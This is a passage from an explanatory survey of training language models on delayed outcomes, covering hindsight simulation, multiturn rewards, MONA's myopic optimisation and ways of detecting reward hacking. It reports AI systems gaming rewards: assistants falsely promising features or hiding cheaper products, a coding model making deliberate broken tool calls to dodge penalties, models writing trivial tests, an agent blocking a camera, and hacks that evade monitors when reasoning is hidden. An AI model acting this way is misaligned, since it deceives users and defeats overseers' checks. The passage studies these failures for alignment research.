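Liang and colleagues change the moment of judgement instead. Exposing real people to bad purchases for the sake of training data would be costly and unethical, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated customer who has a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution.
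2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, supplies the outcome, such as whether the chosen television really is 8K.
4. The customer compares two shops' service, knowing both the conversations and the outcomes, and picks the better one.
5. PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these preferences.

Ordinary training in the same experiment leaves out the third step. With it, the customer's rating approximates the hindsight value:

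hindsight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs.

The customer's beliefs z still appear in this formula because a false promise does harm by changing what the customer buys. But the promise must not change the simulated product. If the world model treated the chat's claim that "this set is 8K" as fact, it would predict a happy customer with an 8K television, and the lie would again get a high rating. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

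They argue that even an inaccurate world model is safe in this respect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says. This independence removes the reward for lying about the outcome, but the assistant may still be able to exploit the mistakes in other ways. If the world model wrongly treats every expensive television as 8K, the assistant could earn high ratings by steering customers towards expensive sets. The world model is part of the proxy reward, so a policy can over-optimise against it.

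The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, stopping after 30 days could change the result by up to 73% of the largest possible difference, and stopping after 300 days by up to about 5%. These are upper bounds, and the change would be much smaller for something like a television's resolution, which is obvious on the first day. It might come much closer to the bound for advice about a career or a marriage.

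### What hindsight changed

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. For each task, the researchers generated 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, along with 1,200 test scenarios. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B with simulated customers. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and utility is scored as before.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
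|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The main world model had 70 billion parameters, but using the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead still produced most of the improvement. This supports the claim that the simulation does not need to be very accurate, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a product has a feature.

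Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement and a choice of products with hidden features. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide. After rating the service, buyers found out whether their purchase met the requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

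| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings given straight after the chat were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Once people knew the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point.

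This is strong evidence about the two finished assistants but weaker evidence about hindsight in ordinary life. All the feedback used in training came from a language model. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so participants couldn't ask the assistant unexpected questions. The median session lasted just under five minutes, so the "later" rating came at most minutes after the first. People who bought nothing got no further information, so they never found out whether the assistant had been right to discourage them from buying.

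A separate check compared the simulated customer with 30 real people, and the model's preferred shop matched their majority choice in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten in about one trial in twenty.

Training on shopping alone also changed results on unrelated tests. On one set of tests of whether a model invents facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. Hindsight training may therefore have taught the model something about honesty that applies outside shopping.

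Hindsight training still left one kind of deception unpunished. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant said only A was suitable. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, but paid $180 more than necessary. Under this partial hindsight, customers learn about the product they bought but not the alternatives, so a customer who never hears about option B has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with full information about the outcome, but feedback in real shops is usually partial.

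### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Some later effects appear before the chat is over. A user asks for a program without saying how it should handle errors. A complete-looking answer gets a better score than a question, even if the user then spends six messages correcting it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply a multiturn-aware reward, which is the expected value of the whole conversation if the assistant sends that reply:

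reward for a reply = the average of R over possible continuations,

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score.

Task success measures how closely the final document, program or answer matches what the user wanted. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

To estimate the average, the researchers have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation several times for a few turns, then score each continuation and average the scores. They found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation. PPO can train on these rewards directly, while DPO uses the replies with higher rewards as the preferred ones.

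They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and compared the result with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. "Document match" measures overlap with a target article.

| Model | Document match | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
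| Trained with DPO on fresh conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% relative to the model with instructions, which for the DPO version amounts to between 1.8 and 4 points on each task. In their document task, rewards that scored only the immediate reply did worse than the multiturn-aware reward, even when they included efficiency and engagement.

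The training also made the model more likely to ask for clarification on a separate set of questions. The model did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained model rose.

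Participants gave these ratings during the conversation and just after it. That timing is reasonable for a blog post, which the writer can read and judge, but it would not help with the television because the customer would still be guessing. An assistant might need both Liang and colleagues' change to what the evaluator knows and Wu and colleagues' change to which replies share the credit. However, some researchers argue that rewarding later effects makes reward hacking over several steps more likely.

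### Training on outcomes that really happened

A developer who can observe outcomes can train on them instead of simulating them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on what users do after the model responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, collects users' reactions as rewards, trains on them, tests the updated model and releases it. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

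Feedback from real users did not prevent reward hacking. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to open a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the bad reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Wu and colleagues were training their model to ask more questions, but for this model, asking questions was partly a way to avoid being judged. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the rewards.

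Their feedback arrives within about an hour, which lets them train each version on its own results. They warn that training on older versions' results would make over-optimisation more likely. With a five-hour cycle and a 30-day delay, the company would release about 144 newer versions before the first outcome came in. An edit that survives for an hour may also contain a fault that nobody notices until the following month.

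Delayed rewards suit forecasting better than advice. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that gives language models 500 prediction questions a day and trains them with GRPO, using rewards based on what happens. A model's forecast of an election or a share price normally doesn't affect the result, so no special design is needed to keep the outcome independent of the model's claims. Advice is harder because it is meant to influence what the user does.

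Business decisions also influence their own results. In the clearest 2026 experiment on them, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) again uses simulation, with a model running a wholesale food business for 90 simulated days. If the model fails to deliver an order in full, the customer orders less in the following weeks. The model can prevent this by buying emergency stock at about two and a half times the usual price.

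Existing models often failed to act on delayed effects even when they identified them. Nine leading models ran 323 quarters in which customers reacted to missed deliveries. In 69 of these quarters, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall, but it protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of those 69.

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on four of the simulated businesses. The model practised by taking over from other models partway through a quarter. In early trials, rewards for restocking individual items well had raised daily scores but worsened 90-day results. The short-term proxy failed here even though there was no customer to flatter.

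On a business it had never seen, the trained model reversed its decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could easily be zero. Learning to account for one delayed consequence did not teach the model to run the whole business well. The final system still lost $4,495 per quarter, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 on the same business. Protecting customers consistently also exposed another weakness, which was that the model kept too little stock early in the quarter and had to keep paying for emergency supplies.

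### Asking people again after they have acted

For most advice, no business account or code history records the outcome, so someone has to ask the user. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users to rate a chat on a topic such as travel or shopping after it ends. When the extension later detects an email that seems to concern the same decision, such as a hotel booking, it asks them to rate the chat again.

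Eight people used it for two weeks. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Others changed their ratings after running code or checking other websites.

Of the five measures, only the drop in trust had a p-value below 0.05 (0.045), and one such result in five tests could well be chance. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. A matching email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. The repeated surveys may also have changed people's opinions, and one participant said they had made them more aware of how often the chatbot agreed with them.

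Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed that it is possible to collect delayed ratings and that people do revise their judgements. They trained no model on these ratings, so their study doesn't show that the revised ratings would produce a better model.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. They argue that immediate approval works well enough as feedback on code or summaries, but people now ask language models about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where a welcome answer and a useful one often differ. They cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve, and another in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them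 and less willing to act for others' benefit.

One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply, and may be true. No single reply looks wrong, but hearing it every week for months can keep the user from facing the fact that the person probably isn't interested.

Anderson and colleagues describe ways to train on the longer course of events, from cheapest to most expensive:

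- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or see another person's view. Researchers would first have to confirm that these features predict good outcomes.
- Train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards along the way. Potential-based shaping can spread the credit without changing the best policy, but somebody still has to define a good outcome.
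- Collect reports of regret, clarity or progress weeks later, and train on which whole conversations ended better.

The proposal would also limit unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate a conflict. The user would choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks them through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. No company or research group has yet tested a mode built to this design.

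Some critics would change the product instead of the training, by adding reminders or warnings or giving the model different instructions. Anderson and colleagues reply that these changes would have to keep counteracting the model's training for approval. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to both sides. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the model's instructions, but it still went back to the earlier model.

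### Noisy outcomes and missing answers

A person's life satisfaction depends far more on health, work, money and other people than on a chatbot. Suppose a better model raises users' satisfaction three months later by a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer would need about 1,600 survey answers for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If one user in twenty replies, the developer would have to survey 32,000 users per version. The choice of model would explain only about 0.25% of the variation in answers, so a single answer would be almost entirely noise if used to reward a conversation.

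A large company can survey enough users to average out random noise, but a larger sample won't correct for the people who never answer. Users who followed bad advice may have stopped using the product, while users who have become dependent on it may be happy to fill in a survey.

Ratings given after the outcome is known can also mislead when serious harm is rare. Suppose 100 people ask whether to buy insurance for $100, and one of them will suffer a $50,000 loss. If the assistant tells everyone to skip it, 99 people save $100 and rate the advice 5 out of 5, while one person is ruined and rates it 1, for an average of 4.96. If the assistant tells everyone to buy the insurance and they grudgingly rate the advice 4, the better advice gets the lower score. These ratings are honest and well informed, but a five-point scale can't show how bad the loss was.

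A model that predicts later outcomes could fill gaps in the outcome data and provide rewards sooner, but its predictions would be another proxy, so developers would still need to limit optimisation against them.

### Privacy, paternalism and who chooses the horizon

To find out how advice turned out, a company has to connect a private conversation with what the user did next. The browser extension limits this intrusion by keeping the browsing history on the user's computer and, after a related email arrives, asking permission to share only the relevant sites visited between the chat and the email. Anderson and colleagues likewise want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which may shape users' lives without anyone checking the effects. That criticism is fair, but there is still a trade-off,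 because the more freely people can decline, the less the remaining answers represent those who do.

A model trained to improve people's lives may start to lecture them. Anderson and colleagues propose that the model briefly explain any disagreement, refer to goals the user has stated, and let the user overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because default settings and labels also influence people. For example, a mode called "coach" sounds better for users than one called "concierge", regardless of what either mode does.

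How long we wait before collecting feedback can determine which advice counts as good. A student asks for help with an essay the night before it is due. Writing the essay for them will probably score best if they rate the help the next morning, but teaching them the subject may score higher if they rate it after the exam two months later. After a year, the student may have changed course and may wish they had slept instead.

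Developers currently choose when to collect feedback, and they usually take whatever comes soonest. Letting the user choose seems better, but the student at midnight would probably pick the shortest horizon available. A later rating isn't automatically right either, because people get used to improvements and forget what a problem was like. Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately treat neither of a user's two ratings as the correct one. In the television example, the later rating is clearly better because the customer has learned a fact. With advice about how to live, the person may have learned something or may just want different things, and a training signal that records only the new score doesn't show which.

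## Should training reward a model for the later effects of its actions?

Hindsight ratings and rewards for whole conversations both give a model credit for what happens after it acts, which can also reward it for making the later judgement easier to pass. Suppose the shopping assistant lists what a customer needs, then recommends a television, and the customer checks the television against the list before rating the service. If the list gets credit for that rating, training favours careful lists, because they lead to better recommendations. But if the customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it, training also favours leaving it off the list, because the recommended television is then more likely to pass the customer's check.

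A longer optimisation horizon lets training find useful plans whose benefits come later, but also plans that raise the reward by corrupting a later evaluation. The reward alone doesn't show which kind of plan produced it.

*MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, divides reward hacking into single-step and multi-step kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the policy gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were necessary for the high return. (A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so a chatbot's step is usually a whole message rather than a token.) Falsely promising an 8K television is a single-step hack. Shortening the list is the first half of a multi-step hack, and an overseer who reads only the list might see nothing wrong.

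Short horizons also cause problems, as they did in training on immediate ratings. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets add to the pressure for quick, agreeable replies.

A short horizon also doesn't remove every incentive to influence the people who give the ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes several effects of the horizon's length. If a kind of influence takes at least ten steps, an agent trained with a five-step horizon can't carry it out during training. With a slightly longer horizon, the agent may be able to carry it out but not have time to gain more reward than it gives up. But some influence, such as flattery, works within one step, and a longer horizon can remove some of the incentives for it. For example, a false promise is no longer worthwhile if the reward also counts the customer's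 anger a week later.

### Optimising each step alone

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ × (expected return from the next state onward).

MONA sets γ to zero, which removes everything after the current step, and adds an overseer's forecast in its place:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

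Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

With made-up numbers, the shopping assistant's choice of list might look like this:

| List | Approval of the list | Reward for the recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
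| Shortened | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training with γ = 1 compares the totals and favours the shortened list, while MONA compares 0.8 with 0.6 and favours the full one. MONA still uses the reward for the recommendation to train the recommendation, but not to train the list. The overseer only has to rate the vaguer list slightly lower, and doesn't have to recognise the trick. If the overseer rated the lists equally, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would still favour the short one.

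Approval is a kind of reward shaping, because it adds an estimate of future usefulness to the reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, approval is meant to determine which action is best. A potential-based bonus couldn't do this when γ = 0, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

MONA also differs from the usual way of training on process rewards. The usual method rewards each step too, but it then adds the rewards up, so an early step still gets credit for the rewards of later steps.

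The paper's main theorem is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has one only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval. The proof uses a causal diagram to show that, under MONA, no path runs from an action through a later state to anything that counts towards that action's score.

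So the agent still has an incentive to win approval by bad means, such as making a list look more complete than it is. The theorem also describes what training rewards, and the finished model may behave differently. It could keep a habit of hacking from earlier training, or carry out the first half of a hack because that step happened to look good.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

The clearest experiment with a language model resembles the shopping list example. For each Python problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote the program. A separate copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

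The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the tests also got credit for the program's score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a higher measured reward than MONA but worse programs, which did badly on good tests that the model hadn't written. One problem asked for a program to sort a list. After about 500 training steps, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant. For the sorting problem, the MONA model used Python's sorting function.

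The researchers also checked that both models had tried multi-step hacks during training. MONA had not simply avoided finding them; it didn't reinforce them.

Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, presses Lindner, one of the researchers, on this result. Because a trivial test can still be correct, a judge that scored only correctness would have rewarded ten trivial tests as much as ten thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would have favoured the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the judge probably preferred more comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. He considers this preference realistic, because a person who couldn't fully evaluate the tests would still find ten identical ones odd.

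That is a fair defence, but it narrows the result. MONA worked here with an overseer that seems to have at least mildly disfavoured the first half of the hack. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the overseer were indifferent or slightly preferred short, tidy tests.

The set-up was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this to leave room for improvement during training, because Gemini already solved such problems well. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what the model explored.

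### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small game that allows longer plans. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box there. The agent earns 1 point per box, loses 0.01 per move, and has at most 50 moves. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it put both boxes in the hole and score twice.

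The researchers first computed a policy that pushes only one box into the hole. They then set the approval for each move to the value of the resulting position under that policy. Blocking the camera doesn't help the policy push in one box, so it earned no extra approval.

They then varied the horizon from 1 step to the full 50, using exact calculation instead of a neural network. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did what they intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera when it started from certain positions, and with a long enough horizon it always did. It switched to blocking the camera when the horizon covered the steps between blocking it and collecting the extra point.

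Next they added random errors to the approval, to simulate an overseer with poorer foresight. An agent with a short horizon and a bad overseer often failed to get a box into the hole. Lengthening the horizon helped, because the actual reward could then make up for the errors in the approval. Even with large errors, some horizons produced the intended behaviour without hacking. Lindner told Filan that this range might run from about 5 to 15 steps. The range narrows as the overseer gets worse, because the agent needs a longer horizon to succeed, while the horizon at which hacking becomes worthwhile hardly changes.

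An agent trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so approval based on very bad foresight can be less safe than none.

In a version with four boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the setup. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is encouraging if dangerous plans tend to be complicated, but a developer won't know how many steps the shortest dangerous plan takes, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

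The result was the same with a neural network trained using PPO: the agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA even corrected a policy that initially hacked every time, which supports the claim that it changes what training rewards and not only what the agent tries.

Random errors are an easy test, though, because an overseer who errs at random will rarely approve every step of a harmful plan. An overseer with a consistent bias might, and Lindner said it is an open question whether real biases would have this effect.

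Changing the horizon also has less regular effects than the game suggests. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. One that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. *MONA* uses an example of this kind to explain why it couldn't prove that a longer horizon always brings more reward, or that a short one always rules out multi-step hacks.

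### When the forecast contains the outcome

In a third experiment, a model assessed simulated loan applications, with a monitor meant to prevent it from using the applicants' nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to use nationality despite the monitor, but MONA did not.

The researchers then based approval on the score a second model got when it finished the task, instead of on a judge's opinion of the first step. This second model was frozen, so training never changed it. Training still optimised each step alone, so the agent had no later steps of its own to coordinate with, yet the hacking returned. The agent learned to produce first steps that led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision, and the score favoured decisions based on nationality.

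So it isn't enough to shorten the horizon. If the approval contains the outcome, credit for the outcome reaches the first step anyway. *MONA* lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
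4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases. From the third option onward, a hack can raise the approval without anyone recognising it as a hack. Traders in a prediction market who bet on the final score would profit from noticing that an exploit will raise it, without having to mention that the exploit is undesirable.

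A person's imagination can have the same weakness. Filan puts to Lindner an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, sees that it will sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer has rewarded a long-term plan, even though training optimised only one paragraph.

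Lindner agreed that such a policy could be the best one under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. In the discussion that followed, they narrowed the danger to overseers who foresee the payoff but not the method. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff gives no credit for it, and one who also foresees the method will object to it. Lindner couldn't think of many plausible cases where a person would foresee only the payoff.

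Filan offered an example in which an agent proposes setting up a company or a program to pursue some target. The overseer can correctly predict that the company or program will hit the target without being able to predict how. People delegate work on these terms, so the case doesn't seem exotic, and it may be the most serious objection to relying on human foresight. Forbidding the agent to delegate would help only if the overseer could recognise delegation, which includes acts as ordinary as asking a colleague for a favour.

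One of the paper's theorems supports this. It shows that if the approval equals the future return that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for ordinary reinforcement learning. This is reassuring if the reward is right, but if it is flawed, the optimal policy may be a reward hack, and an overseer who forecasts the score perfectly would then lead the agent to it. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan is good rather than predict how well it will score.

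### Foresight or hindsight?

Hindsight simulation shows the evaluator an outcome before asking for a rating, which places it near the fourth item on the list. *MONA* criticises it for this reason. In that paper's terms, Liang and colleagues treated sycophancy, a single-step hack, with feedback that encourages multi-step hacks. The experiment with the frozen model is a concrete example of this danger. *MONA* recommends basing feedback on foresight and addressing single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving people better tools for checking what an AI has done.

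The best reply is that Liang and colleagues keep the simulated facts independent of the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't make a television 8K in the simulation by saying it is.

This addresses the worry that a model will fake the outcome, but it only partly addresses the loan result. The correct answers in the loan data were also fixed in advance, so nothing the agent wrote could alter them. In both experiments, a model wrote some text, someone else read it and made a decision, and fixed facts determined the score. But the scores measured different things. The researchers had built the loan data so that using nationality raised the score, although they didn't want the model to use it. In the shop, the score mostly reflected what the customer wanted, a suitable television.

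Hindsight is therefore about as reliable as the outcome it reveals. Showing the evaluator an outcome close to the intended objective removes the reward for false promises, but if the outcome is a flawed proxy, training can directly reward the model for exploiting the flaw.

Foresight has a similar weakness, because the ratings that led to the false promises were also forecasts. An overseer with access to the shop's product table would have rated those promises lower immediately. Both methods need a judge with some information that the model being trained doesn't control, but the judge gets it at different points in the two papers.

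Several differences between the experiments leave the dispute open:

- The shopping assistant gave one consultation and the customer made one decision. The assistant had no later evaluation to corrupt, so the experiment couldn't have revealed the kind of hack that worries MONA's authors. Liang and colleagues say that longer, multi-stage processes will need a more adaptive simulation.
- MONA's language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make multi-step hacking possible. They show that it can happen, not how often it would happen with ordinary advice.
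- The customer's requirement never changed. Over months, an assistant might persuade a customer that resolution doesn't matter, and then get an honest, well-informed top rating for a poor television. Keeping the facts independent is no protection against that. MONA would help only if the overseer's own standards stayed put.

Neither paper tested its method on the other's task. A useful test would let the assistant write the customer's list of requirements and then have the customer judge the delivered television, so that both kinds of hack were possible.

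The two ideas are also partly compatible, because the timing of feedback and the optimisation horizon are separate choices. A developer could collect a rating after each television arrives and use it to train the model only on the consultation that led to the purchase. This would still reward exploiting a flawed outcome measure within one consultation, but it would remove the direct reward for using one consultation to make a good rating easier to get in the next.

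### What MONA gives up

MONA can't reward a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol (move 37) that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* says the method would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example overstates what would be lost, because commentators found the move strange but took it seriously once they saw it. He thinks some opening moves that computers discovered are better examples, and that even those often make sense after a player looks ten moves ahead. Lindner thinks judging an idea is easier than inventing one. He can recognise a good research proposal that he would never have thought of, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher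 than he is.

A theorem gives this some support. If the approval comes from an expert policy's estimate of its own future return, the MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. It is unknown how much more the agent would earn. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur, though he noted that such programs need a lot of computing power.

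MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage this. Sycophancy is a bigger gap. Lindner described ordinary training on human ratings as nearly MONA already, because it usually optimises one response at a time, and chatbots trained this way still learned to flatter. MONA would also not prevent a false promise that a customer believes immediately.

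Developers also have to decide how long each step should be. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Shorter steps are easier to check, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.

Someone also has to supply a forecast for every step, which is a lot of work for a person. One alternative is to train a model to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with two simple classifiers. One predicted whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The table compares the best run with the results that the original researchers released for PPO.

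| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they aren't a new replication. The third is hard to interpret because training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the settings had only one run each. An agent that usually fails to move one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by moving in two. Heath points out that longer training might have produced either competence or hacking. A learned overseer is also another proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors within a single step.

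Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on whether ordinary training would have found a harmful plan, which it doesn't always do. The MONA paper also describes an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

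In early 2025 the researchers wrote that "for current systems, MONA is probably unnecessary" and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. People could still detect and correct most hacks, they argued, and the damage from a missed one was limited. The advice no longer applies once either of these stops being true. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also warned that training a model over a long horizon against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the hacks that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped to test MONA on realistic tasks but hadn't managed to, partly because the language models of the time were too poor at long tasks for reinforcement learning to improve them.

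## How can anyone tell whether the intended goal survived training?

Researchers test whether the intended goal survived training by scoring the policy on a measure other than the training reward, because successful reward hacking raises the training reward just as real improvement does. Five such measures are common, and each misses some failures.

| Measure | What it can miss | How a policy can score well without deserving it |
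|---|---|---|
| Larger "gold" reward model | Mistakes in its own training labels | It exploits errors that the proxy shares |
| AI judge's win rate | Facts it can't check and actions it can't see | It sounds confident or writes at length |
| Held-out metrics | Problems that nobody has built a test for | Developers keep whichever method scores best |
| Hidden tests | Requirements that the tests don't cover | It finds the tests or guesses them |
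| People's later outcomes | Rare harms and people who never reply | It steers people towards results they will rate highly |

### Measures that the policy never trained on

Training a policy on a proxy can also inflate its score on a measure it wasn't trained on, if the two measures share errors. Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed terms with equal variance: true quality, an error shared with the gold model, and an error of its own. On average, optimisation that raises the proxy score by 3 points then raises true quality by 1 and the shared error by 1. The gold score rises by 2, but only half of that increase is real improvement. Two reward models fitted to the same customers' ratings would similarly share any error caused by those customers' belief in an 8K television that doesn't exist.

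AI judges often depend on what a model writes about its own actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports figures from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks in which some AI agents cheated. A judge that saw the full record caught 82% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. When the agents' reasoning was blanked out, leaving only commands and their output, it caught 44%. Part of that drop occurred simply because the full record included the instruction telling the agent to cheat. With that instruction removed and the reasoning reworded to omit explicit mentions of hacking, the judge caught 62%.

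Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector that needs little compute. It caught 83% of hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but a version trained and tested on actions alone caught only 23%. A model that hacks without mentioning it in its reasoning would often evade this monitoring.

Held-out metrics help when developers have been optimising the usual ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks. Because the agents had optimised for those benchmarks, the researchers also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in simulated multi-turn conversations. The improvements carried over for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. This is good evidence against simple overfitting, but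 researchers already knew how to test for all of these failures.

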